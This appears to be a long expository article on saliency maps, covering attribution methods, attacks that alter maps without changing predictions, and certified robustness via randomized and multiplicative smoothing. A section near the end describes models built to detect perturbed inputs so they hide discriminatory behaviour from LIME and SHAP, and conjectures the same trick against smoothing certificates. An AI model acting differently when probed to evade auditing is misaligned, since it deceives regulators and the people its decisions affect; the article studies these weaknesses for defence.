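# Robustness guarantees for saliency maps and their usefulness to people

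## Saliency maps, the attacks on them, and what "robust" and "useful" mean

A saliency map is an image that marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a machine-learning model's prediction. If a classifier labels a chest X-ray "cancer", the map colours the regions that contributed most to that label. The colours represent attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature, in this case each pixel, mattered to one prediction. The words of a text or the columns of a table can also have attributions, though researchers developed most attribution methods with images in mind.

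Deep neural networks need explanation methods such as saliency maps because nobody can read the reasons for a prediction from their millions of parameters. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count attribution among the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. In 2017, three researchers at Stanford found that an invisible change to an image can substantially alter its saliency map without changing the prediction. Others have since built maps that resist such changes, some with mathematical guarantees, but this resistance does not necessarily make a map more helpful to people.

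### How attribution methods work

The oldest method for deep image classifiers starts from a simple case. In a linear model the score for a class is $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and the weight $w_i$ gives exactly how much the score moves when feature $x_i$ moves by one unit. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore used the gradient as the map:

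$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

They took the absolute value of the gradient and kept the largest value across the three colour channels, which gave a map of the whole image from one backward pass through the network. A bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the class score a lot.

Tiny changes can be a poor guide to what mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient gives the only feature no credit at all, although that feature produced the entire output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal (for photographs, usually a black image). The method follows a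 straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which is the full change in output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

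The map depends on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that for the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly between the two features, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second. Neither result is a mistake, because each compares the point with a different baseline. This is one reason there is no reference map for judging whether the others are right.

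Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed to make many noisy copies of the image, compute a gradient map for each and average them:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the cleanest pictures in their tests, and beyond about 50 copies they saw little further change. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, showed what the average converges to: the exact gradient of a different model, which one gets by blurring the original with Gaussian noise. (Some versions average absolute values instead, and then this identity fails.)

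Other widely used methods take different routes.

- **Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weights the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score on each, adds them up and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heat map.
- **LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, greys out random patches of the image, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them.
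- **SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, scores each feature by its contribution to the output, averaged over all the orders in which one could add the features.

### The discovery that maps are fragile

By 2017, researchers knew that small, deliberate changes to an image could flip a network's prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) instead sought changes that would alter the saliency map but not the prediction. They worried about a clinician who uses a saliency map of a pathology slide to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second slide looks identical and gets the same diagnosis, but its map highlights a different part of the tissue, the clinician has no good reason to trust either location.

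They wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. Let $g(x)$ be the map for image $x$, let $D$ measure how different two maps are, and let $\delta$ be the change to the image. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

The first constraint lets no pixel's value change by more than $\epsilon$, which keeps the change invisible. The second keeps the prediction the same. The attacker chooses $D$ to suit the goal. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions, which lower the scores of the pixels that ranked highest at the start, move the map's centre of mass as far as possible, or concentrate the scores in a region the attacker chooses.

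The attacker solves the problem in a few hundred small steps, each in the direction that increases $D$ fastest. But the common ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradient is constant almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to step in. The attacker therefore uses a smooth approximation of the network to search for $\delta$, then tests the finished image on the original network.

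On 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, the attacks changed no label and barely changed the model's confidence. In one case, the map for a trailer truck moved to the cloud above it. Random noise also disrupted the maps. When each pixel moved up or down at random by 8 units, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for each of the three methods tested. That figure overstates the visible change, because the noise reshuffled scores locally and left the overall shape of the maps mostly in place. The deliberate attacks moved the shape as well. Integrated Gradients held up best of the three methods but was still vulnerable.

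Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can choose the entire saliency map. Their attack alters an image to minimise both the distance between its map and a target map and the change in the network's whole output vector. In one demonstration, a photograph of a dog received the saliency map of a cat. In another, the map displayed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. They tested the attack on 100 randomly chosen images for each of six attribution methods. Every classification stayed the same, the median change in the output was around 0.001, and the maps closely matched their targets. They traced the weakness to the curvature of the network's output surface.

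This result is stronger than the earlier one because an attacker who can choose what a map shows can make it look sensible while it highlights the wrong thing. Readers are less likely to notice that than a scrambled map, which looks odd.

Both attacks needed access to the network's internals, but later attacks need less, so keeping a model private may offer less protection than it first seemed. *eXIAA* (2025) presents an attack that needs neither the weights nor the architecture. It takes the explanation of an image from the runner-up class and uses it to alter the target image in a single step. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends the idea to vision-language models, which relate images to text, with an attack that needs only partial knowledge of the system. All of these attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and it is unclear how often anyone would use them in practice.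 Ordinary noise and measurement differences between devices are at least as important a reason to care about fragile maps.

### What "robust" means

The usual formal definition of a robust map comes from a general way of bounding how fast a function can change. In the version of Wang and colleagues, an attribution method $g$ is robust at the input $x$, with constant $\lambda$ and radius $r$, if

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le \lambda\, \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le r$$

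This is a local Lipschitz condition. Within distance $r$ of the input, the map may change by at most $\lambda$ times as much as the input does. Researchers call this property attributional robustness; "map stability" is a plainer term. A small $\lambda$ means a stable map. The condition must hold in the worst case, so a successful attack proves that $\lambda$ is at least the change in the map divided by the change in the input. A failed attack does not prove that the map is stable, because a better attack might succeed. Researchers are therefore interested in certificates, which are proofs that a property holds for every change within a stated limit.

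In the one-variable network above, the plain gradient breaks the condition. At $x = 0.999$ the output is 0.999 and the gradient is 1. At $x = 1.001$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. The gradient changes by 1 while the input changes by 0.002, so $\lambda$ must be at least 500. The two points can be arbitrarily close to the kink, so no finite $\lambda$ is large enough. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives 0.999 and 1 at the same two points, a change of just 0.001. However, Integrated Gradients is only partly protected in networks with many inputs, and it was among the six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated.

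Map stability is different from the robustness of predictions, which means that the label stays the same under small changes to the input. The attacks change the map while keeping the label constant. Ghorbani and colleagues also compared the direction of change that disturbs the map most with the direction that disturbs the prediction most for 1,000 small images, and concluded that the two directions can be at right angles to each other. A defence against one kind of fragility therefore does not necessarily help with the other.

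Another property, which may be called prediction stability, concerns whether the highlighted pixels are enough to determine the prediction. To test it, one keeps only the pixels that the map marks as important, blanks out the rest, and then gradually restores them. The map passes if the prediction never changes along the way. Passing does not guarantee that the map itself will stay similar when the image changes slightly. Nor does a map that stays the same under every small change necessarily highlight pixels that determine the prediction.

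A saliency map can also be too stable. If an adversarial change flips the prediction, the reasons for the prediction have presumably changed too, so the map should change. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, ask for a map that stays stable under harmless changes but shifts when an attack alters the decision. The Lipschitz condition covers only the first requirement, because it doesn't refer to the prediction.

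### Faithful, plausible, useful

The condition also does not measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model relied on. A method that highlights the centre of every image has $\lambda = 0$, the best possible value, but gives no information about any model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats faithfulness as distinct from robustness and gives a practical reason for wanting each. An unfaithful explanation leads people to wrong conclusions about the model, while an unstable one misleads them because they assume that an explanation for one input also holds for another that looks the same.

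An unstable map can be faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient maps before and after their attack both correctly measure the network's sensitivity, each at its own input, and that the fragility is in the network rather than the map. On that reading, a method that steadies the map without changing the network risks hiding that fragility.

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing. It is the easiest of these qualities to judge, so people often use it as a substitute for the others. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle in a gradient map came from meaningless local fluctuation, but acknowledged that they could not tell in advance whether it came instead from scattered pixels that the network really used. With no correct map to compare against, they assessed their smoothed maps largely by eye, checking for instance whether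 the highlights fell on the object. This is good evidence that smoothing makes maps look better, but weak evidence that it makes them more accurate.

Usefulness is a measured improvement in how well people do a task when they have the explanation. Subhash and colleagues distinguish it from any property that can be computed from the map and the model alone. A common test is simulatability, or how well a person can predict the model's outputs. Usefulness depends on who is reading the explanation and why. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an explanation that suits a machine-learning engineer may be too hard for a lay reader to understand.

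A chest X-ray from Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, shows how far these qualities can separate. The patient has lung cancer and the model predicts it correctly. When someone adds watermarks to the X-ray, the model still predicts cancer, but the saliency map now highlights the watermarks. (A watermark is a visible change, larger than the attacks allow. The same survey shows an invisible change doing similar damage to the map of a COVID-19 X-ray.)

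The new map is implausible, since no radiologist diagnoses cancer from a watermark, but it may well be faithful. Jyoti and colleagues read it as a sign that the model used the watermarks, which would be a serious defect. However, the model had already predicted cancer from the unmarked X-ray, so it did not need the watermarks, and the map could instead reflect a quirk of the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an empirical test that reliably distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method. The map does not help a physician find the tumour and might mislead them. If it is faithful, it gives a useful warning to an engineer deciding whether the hospital should install the model.

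Suppose a more robust method restores the original map, with the highlights back on the lung. If the model never relied on the watermarks, this is an improvement. If it did, the map is now stable and plausible but false, and the engineer has lost the warning that the model relies on them. The inequality with $\lambda$ holds in both cases.

A saliency map that will not change seems to help its reader only if it is also linked to the model and to what the reader is trying to do. Researchers disagree about which link matters most and how to establish it, and their positions fall roughly into four views.

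One view is that the saliency map should carry a certificate that the highlighted pixels will stay the same under any small change to the input. Another is that the certificate should cover the prediction, with a proof that the highlighted features are enough to keep it unchanged as other features are restored. A third group would change the model, in the expectation that a better-behaved network will produce maps that people can read. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) takes this approach, combining training on adversarially perturbed images with smoothing of the network's internal features. The remaining view is that usefulness can be established only by experiments in which people do a task with and without the maps, not by any property of the map or the model.

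## The view that the saliency map itself should be certified

Researchers who want certified saliency maps base their argument on the needs of people who act on the maps. A clinician using one to choose a biopsy site, for example, needs to know that no small change to the slide, deliberate or accidental, could have moved the highlights. Showing that the map survives every known attack is not enough, because some other small change might still move them.

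Sometimes no person checks the saliency map. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, point to medical systems that pass saliency maps to a further step, such as a pipeline that analyses slides of colon tumours. People who do look at the map may not notice a problem. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, observe that doctors and other users often lack the technical background to spot a manipulated map.

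Adversarial training, the usual defence for predictions, does little to protect saliency maps. It means training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's error. Levine and colleagues tested it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. When they attacked the network's saliency maps, an average of 58.5 percent of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter, compared with 57.3 percent for an ordinary network. Training the network specifically against attacks on its maps raised the figure above 80 percent, but that result also covers only one attack.

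### How noise yields a proof

Most map certificates rely on randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its current form in 2019 to protect predictions. The method makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer.

The vote changes slowly as the input changes, because the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer A on a noisy copy of $x$. Levine and colleagues prove a version of the key inequality that holds for any model and any second input $x'$:

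$$\Phi^{-1}\big(p(x')\big) \ge \Phi^{-1}\big(p(x)\big) - \frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\sigma}$$

Here $\|x'-x\|_2$ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. For instance, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.674$.

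Answer A keeps its majority as long as $p(x')$ stays above one half, which means as long as the right-hand side is positive. If A's share of the vote at $x$ is at least $\tau$, then A wins at every input closer than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

This is the certified radius, the largest change that the certificate covers. The argument does not depend on any particular attack or require access to the model's internals. The only uncertainty comes from estimating $p(x)$ with a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

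### Certificates for the map as a whole

Levine and colleagues were the first to carry this over to the top-k intersection, the number of the $K$ highest-scored pixels that two maps share. They average the maps of many noisy copies, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write $\bar h_{[i]}$ for the $i$-th highest score in the averaged map and $\rho$ for the longest change the attacker may make. At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels are sure to survive if

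$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge \bar h_{[2K-i]}$$

The 2 in front of $\rho$ allows for an attacker who lowers one pixel's score and raises another's with the same change. The rank $2K-i$ comes from counting replacements. To push more than $K-i$ pixels out of the top $K$, an attacker must replace them with as many from below rank $K$, and at least one of those must come from below rank $2K-i$. If that pixel cannot overtake any of the top $i$, all of the top $i$ stay in the top $K$.

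Suppose $K = 100$, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\rho = 0.03$, and the 60th-ranked pixel has a score of 0.80. Ignoring sampling error, the left-hand side is about 0.67. If the 140th-ranked pixel scores no more than that, at least 60 of the top 100 pixels must stay in the top 100 under any change of length 0.03.

Plain SmoothGrad, the averaged gradient map, gave useless certificates. With the 50 copies its inventors recommended, the possible sampling error on a standard ImageNet image was 0.395 in each direction, so a certificate required two pixels' scores to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1. Using 8,192 copies cut the error to 0.031, but the bounds were still too weak. Levine and colleagues therefore replaced the scores in each noisy map with 1 for the highest-ranked pixels and 0 for the rest before averaging, so that a pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it ranked near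 the top. This version, Sparsified SmoothGrad, gave meaningful certificates on ImageNet for changes of length 0.03. Capping the top 1 percent of scores and zeroing the low ones worked almost as well, which suggests that a few extreme scores had compressed the rest into a narrow range.

A map with a weak certificate is not necessarily fragile. Levine and colleagues also tried a variant that averages squared gradients. Its best certificate on ImageNet guaranteed an overlap of 0.02 percent, but on a set of small photographs the variant resisted attacks about as well as a method closely related to the certifiable one.

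Other researchers have bounded the angle between the old map and the new one. They treat each map as a long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An early attempt, by Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations*, assumed that the network was close to linear around the input. Their 2024 method drops that assumption. It averages the maps of points drawn evenly from a ball of radius $r$ around the input. When the input moves, the ball moves with it, and only the parts outside the overlap can alter the average. Their lower bound on the cosine similarity is

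$$T = \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + M^2\,V_U^2/V_S^2}}$$

where $h$ is the averaged map, $M$ is an upper limit on the size of any single map, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls.

On ImageNet, Wang and Kong obtained bounds between about 0.17 and 0.30. These correspond to angles of roughly 73 to 80 degrees, so a map could change almost completely and still satisfy them. They also attacked images of handwritten digits, 200,000 for each setting, and no map fell below the bound.

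However, the formula fails as a guarantee for the simple model $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, whose gradient map is (1, 0) where $x_1$ is larger and (0, 1) where $x_2$ is larger. If two balls touch at the line $x_1 = x_2$, one on each side, their averaged maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0. But $\|h\|$ and $M$ are both 1 and $V_U$ is twice $V_S$, so the formula gives a lower bound of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. The formula is right when the map shifts at right angles to its old direction, but a shift that also shrinks the old component produces a wider angle. The 200,000 failed attacks per setting did not expose this gap, which somewhat supports using proofs over tests, as long as someone checks the proofs.

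### Certifying one pixel at a time

Even a sound whole-image score is not much help to the clinician, who may learn that at least 60 of the top 100 pixels will survive but not which 60. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) instead certify each pixel separately.

Anani and colleagues borrow a method from image segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in a picture, for example as road, car or pedestrian. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) had shown how to certify such labels. Anani and colleagues treat a saliency map as a segmentation with two labels, "important" and "not important". With their default settings, the procedure for one image is as follows.

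1. Make 100 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ to each.
2. Compute a saliency map for every copy with any attribution method.
3. In each map, replace the top $K$ percent of pixels with 1 and the rest with 0.
4. For each pixel, count how many copies gave it a 1 and how many gave it a 0.
5. If the evidence is strong enough that one label's true share of the vote exceeds $\tau = 0.75$, certify the pixel with that label. Otherwise abstain, and colour the pixel grey.

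Every certified pixel then has the same radius, $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. Abstaining on some pixels makes the method workable, because if it had to certify every pixel, a single unstable one could reduce the radius for the whole map to zero.

In step 5, Fischer and colleagues limit the chance of even one false certificate in the whole image to 0.001. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so an error rate of 0.001 for each pixel would allow about 50 false certificates per map. The simplest way to meet the stricter limit is to divide 0.001 by the number of pixels, and a pixel then needs about 96 of the 100 votes.

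Suppose the photograph shows a fish and $K$ is 50. A pixel on the fish's eye that ranks in the top half in 98 of the 100 copies is certified as important. A pixel on the fin that does so in 80 copies goes grey. Although 80 percent is more than $\tau$, 100 copies are too few to rule out a true share below 75 percent. A background pixel that ranks in the top half in only 2 copies is certified as not important, because the other 98 copies count as votes for "not important".

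The same arithmetic explains why the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method when Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95. A pixel whose true share is exactly 95 percent gets all 100 votes about 0.6 percent of the time. That is far more often than the correction allows, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. Certifying a pixel at that threshold would take a unanimous vote across about 350 copies.

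### Which methods earn certificates

Anani and colleagues ran the procedure on 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers: four convolutional networks and one vision transformer, for which they left out two of the methods. They used 100 images that the models classified with high confidence. They computed each map at both the input pixels and the network's final spatial layer, and enlarged the coarse maps from that layer to the size of the image.

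At the input, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and records how the output responds. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer, came second. Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods had almost no certified pixels, because their pixel rankings changed from one noisy copy to the next. All the methods did better at the final layer, where fine noise has less effect.

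The share of certified pixels includes both those certified as important and those certified as unimportant. When $K$ is 5, at most about 5 percent of the map can be certified as important, and nearly all the rest of the share comes from pixels certified as unimportant. A high share therefore does not mean that much of the highlighted region will stay highlighted.

Anani and colleagues tested whether the certified pixels were in the right place by joining four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and generating an explanation for one class. They measured what fraction of the pixels certified as important fell in the correct quarter, where chance would give 25 percent. With $K$ at 10, RISE, LRP and Occlusion, which slides a blank patch over the image, scored almost perfectly at the input. Part of the gain from a low $K$ is automatic, because a $K$ high enough to select half of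 the grid's pixels selects more than can fit into one quarter.

Certification also seemed to improve the maps. For gradient methods at the input, the certified pixels fell in the correct quarter more reliably than the original scores did. Anani and colleagues suggest that the vote discards highlights in the wrong quarter because they are less stable. Raising $\tau$ from 0.60 to 0.75 also improved localisation. These results are probably the best evidence that certification can help readers in ways other than resisting attack, though for the gradient methods they concern the few pixels that remain after the vote.

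The third test deleted the pixels certified as important, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the model's confidence in its original answer. If the pixels mattered, confidence should fall quickly. At the input, RISE and LRP produced the steepest drops and Grad-CAM the smallest. But the test deletes few pixels for a method that has few certified, so some of the advantage of RISE and LRP may reflect having more pixels to delete.

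The tests can also disagree. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and a variant called guided backpropagation produced nearly constant grid patterns. These had very high certification rates but located the right image no better than chance. Deleting their certified pixels still made the networks' confidence collapse. Anani and colleagues attribute the collapse to the grid of blanked pixels, which damages any image regardless of what the model relied on.

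The best method also requires a lot of computation. RISE used 6,000 masks for each map, so certifying one image with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs of the classifier.

### How small the certified change is

The default settings give

$$R = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.101$$

on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 such values. If a change of length 0.101 is spread evenly over all of them, each value moves by $0.101/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.00026. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per value, so this is about 0.07 of one level, which the file could not even record. If the whole change falls on a single value, it can be almost 26 levels.

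| Change to the image | Length | Within the radius of 0.101? |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value moves by 25 levels | 0.098 | Yes |
| 665 colour values move by one level each | 0.101 | Yes, just |
| Every colour value moves by one level | 1.52 | No |
| Every colour value moves by 8 levels | 12.2 | No |

The last row is the size of the random noise that Ghorbani and colleagues used to disrupt maps, which is about 120 times the radius. Even camera noise of around one level per value falls outside the radius. A smoothed map may well withstand such changes in practice, since random noise rarely points in the worst possible direction, but the certificate does not prove that it will.

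A larger radius needs either more noise or a higher $\tau$. Anani and colleagues also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, and most methods lost certified pixels as the radius grew. To cover a one-level change to every value with $\tau$ at 0.75, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2.3, which is more than twice the range from black to white and would hide the picture.

This is a serious limitation for the clinician. The certificate covers only input changes much smaller than many that the eye cannot see, so someone could still alter the map with an invisible change to the input outside the certified radius.

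### What exactly the certificate guarantees

If a pixel is certified as important, then for any change to the image within the radius, the pixel will also rank in the top $K$ percent in a majority of the changed image's noisy copies. The chance that this guarantee fails for any pixel in the certified map is at most 0.1 percent.

The certificate covers only a majority vote among rounded maps of noisy copies of the image, so an attacker can still change the Integrated Gradients map of the image itself. If a hospital's software displays the familiar colour map with the word "certified" beside it, the reader is looking at a map that the proof doesn't cover. The rounding also discards information. The highest-scored pixel and one that only just makes the top half get the same label, although Anani and colleagues recover a rough ranking by overlaying maps with different values of $K$.

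The certified map may also look different if someone recomputes it on the changed image. The proof used by Fischer and colleagues and by Anani and colleagues guarantees that a certified pixel keeps its majority label. This is slightly weaker than their wording, which reads as though the certified label stays exactly the same. A pixel with 76 percent of the vote on the original image could drop to 52 percent on a changed image at a distance of 0.1. It would keep its majority but fall below $\tau$, so the procedure would colour it grey. An attacker within the radius cannot turn a certified "important" into a certified "not important", but may be able to turn it grey.

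The vote also reflects how the model behaves on grainy images. With $\sigma$ at 0.15, a typical colour value in a noisy copy moves by about 38 of the 256 levels, which is plainly visible. A model that uses fine texture on clean photographs may rely on rough shapes when noise hides the texture, and the certified map would then show those shapes.

Summaries can easily leave out these conditions. The plain-language summary of *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* says that the method shows which parts of an image "truly matter". The proof establishes only that the vote for certain pixels is stable. The main evidence that the model relied on those pixels is the deletion test. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues warn of the same problem with certificates for predictions, where users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness may themselves create security risks.

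### Whether the certificate covers the prediction

Anani and colleagues set out to stop attacks that change the map but not the prediction. Their proof doesn't assume that the prediction stays the same, so it covers every change to the input within the radius, including any that flips the prediction. Because the certificate doesn't guarantee the prediction, a model could diagnose one slide as benign and a nearly identical one as malignant, with the same certified highlights on both.

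One could take a second vote, on the model's predictions for the same noisy copies, and certify the winner. That certificate would apply to the winning prediction, not to the model's answer on the clean image, so the hospital would have to use the winning prediction as its diagnosis.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Robustness* that the standard notion of map stability largely ignores differences in the model's outputs. They want a measure that exposes weaknesses in the attribution method without counting the network's weaknesses against it.

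Some readers, such as those investigating an attack, need the map to change so that it points to the features the attacker altered. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, point out that existing guarantees for attributions, including those of Anani and colleagues and of Wang and Kong, deal mostly with attackers who preserve the prediction. They consider an attacker who changes the prediction but keeps the explanation the same to hide which features were altered.

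Wang and Jia offer a guarantee for that case. It works for models that already decide by a vote over random subsets of the features (such as the words of a text). A feature's score is proportional to how often the subsets that contain it vote for the winning label. They aim to ensure that if an attacker changes the prediction by altering a few features, some of those features will be among the top-scored. A certificate that the map will not change therefore helps a clinician worried about a redrawn map, but an investigator looking for tampering needs a different one.

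### When the model itself is dishonest

Every certificate described so far applies to a fixed model and covers changes to the input. But the person who supplies the model can mislead readers without changing the input.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a discriminatory model can hide its bias from these two explanation methods. Both rely on altered inputs, which tend to look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues built models that detect the difference, deciding by race or gender on real cases and switching to a harmless rule on altered inputs. In tests on criminal-justice and credit data, LIME and SHAP mostly identified the harmless feature as the important one, while the models discriminated in most or all of the real cases. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

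A map certificate would not detect this. It guarantees only that a model's explanation of an input is similar to its explanations of nearby inputs. If the model is built to give an innocent explanation everywhere near the input, the explanation is stable and the certificate is valid.

Randomized smoothing may even help the deceiver, because it also relies on altered inputs. A model could probably learn to distinguish a clean photograph from one with noise at $\sigma = 0.15$, and behave well only on the noisy ones. All 100 votes would then come from its behavior on noisy photographs, while the patient's diagnosis would come from its behavior on the clean one. Slack and colleagues tested only LIME and SHAP, on tabular data, so extending their result to certified saliency maps is conjecture.

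Whether the gap matters depends on whom the reader has reason to distrust. A hospital that trained its own classifier and worries about tampered scans can reasonably ignore it. But the gap matters to a regulator checking a vendor's model for discrimination, because the vendor has a motive to deceive. The regulator needs evidence about how the model behaves on real cases.

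## The view that the prediction should be certified given the highlighted features

A person who sees part of a scan highlighted will probably assume that this part was enough for the model to reach its diagnosis. A certificate for the saliency map does not show this, because the highlights could stay in place even if the model also needed something elsewhere in the image. Other researchers would therefore certify that the prediction holds as long as the highlighted features are present. It then matters much less whether a small change to the image would move the map.

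Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) argue for this view in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. They took a photograph that a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, classified as a goldfish. They kept the quarter of the patches that SHAP scored highest and blacked out the rest, and the model still predicted "goldfish". When they restored one more patch, it predicted "axolotl". A reader would therefore have been wrong to assume that the highlighted patches guaranteed the prediction.

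This kind of guarantee depends on what the model does, whereas a map can be stable regardless of the model. The method that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable, but it fails here whenever the prediction depends on something near the edge. Highlighting the whole image passes trivially, so the guarantee is informative only when the highlighted set is small.

### Hard and soft stability

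Divide the input $x$ into $n$ features, such as patches or words. A mask $\alpha$ is a list of $n$ ones and zeros, with a 1 for each highlighted feature, and $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with everything else blanked out. Let $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ be the set of masks that keep all the highlighted features and add at most $r$ others. An explanation counts as hard stable at radius $r$ when no mask in that set changes the prediction:

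$$\text{for every } \alpha' \in \Delta_r(\alpha): \quad f(x \odot \alpha) \cong f(x \odot \alpha')$$

where $\cong$ means that the model $f$ predicts the same class for both. A single addition that changes the prediction is enough to break the condition. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, proposed a gentler measure called soft stability. It is the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged:

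$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \cong f(x \odot \alpha)\big]$$

Every addition in $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ is equally likely in this formula. Hard stability is the case $\tau_r = 1$.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a loggerhead sea turtle. The patches LIME selected were enough for a vision transformer to predict the right species, but adding three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef". The explanation is therefore not hard stable at radius 3. Its stability rate at that radius could still be high, if most other choices of three patches leave the prediction unchanged.

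Both definitions compare one masked image with another. Neither requires the model to give the masked image the same label as the full image. Xue and colleagues call that separate property consistency.

### A proof from hiding features at random

With $n - k$ features unhighlighted, there are $2^{n-k}$ ways to add some of them back, far too many to check. Xue and colleagues avoid checking them all by changing the model. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in each copy with probability $\lambda$, blanks out the others and averages the model's class probabilities over the copies. It resembles randomized smoothing but deletes features instead of adding Gaussian noise. They avoided adding noise because it can make a blanked feature non-zero, which leaks information about features that are supposed to be hidden.

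The proof is short. Suppose two masks differ in one feature. In a share $1 - \lambda$ of the copies, the random deletion removes that feature anyway, and the model sees identical inputs. The averaged probability of any class can therefore differ by at most $\lambda$. Adding $r$ features can lower the leading class by at most $r\lambda$ and raise the runner-up by as much, so the prediction is safe up to

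$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the averaged probabilities of the top two classes for the masked input. If these are 0.85 and 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 1/8, then $r$ is 3.2, and the certificate covers any three additional features. By making the deletions depend on one another in a structured way, Xue and colleagues computed the average exactly from 64 copies, so no sampling error remains.

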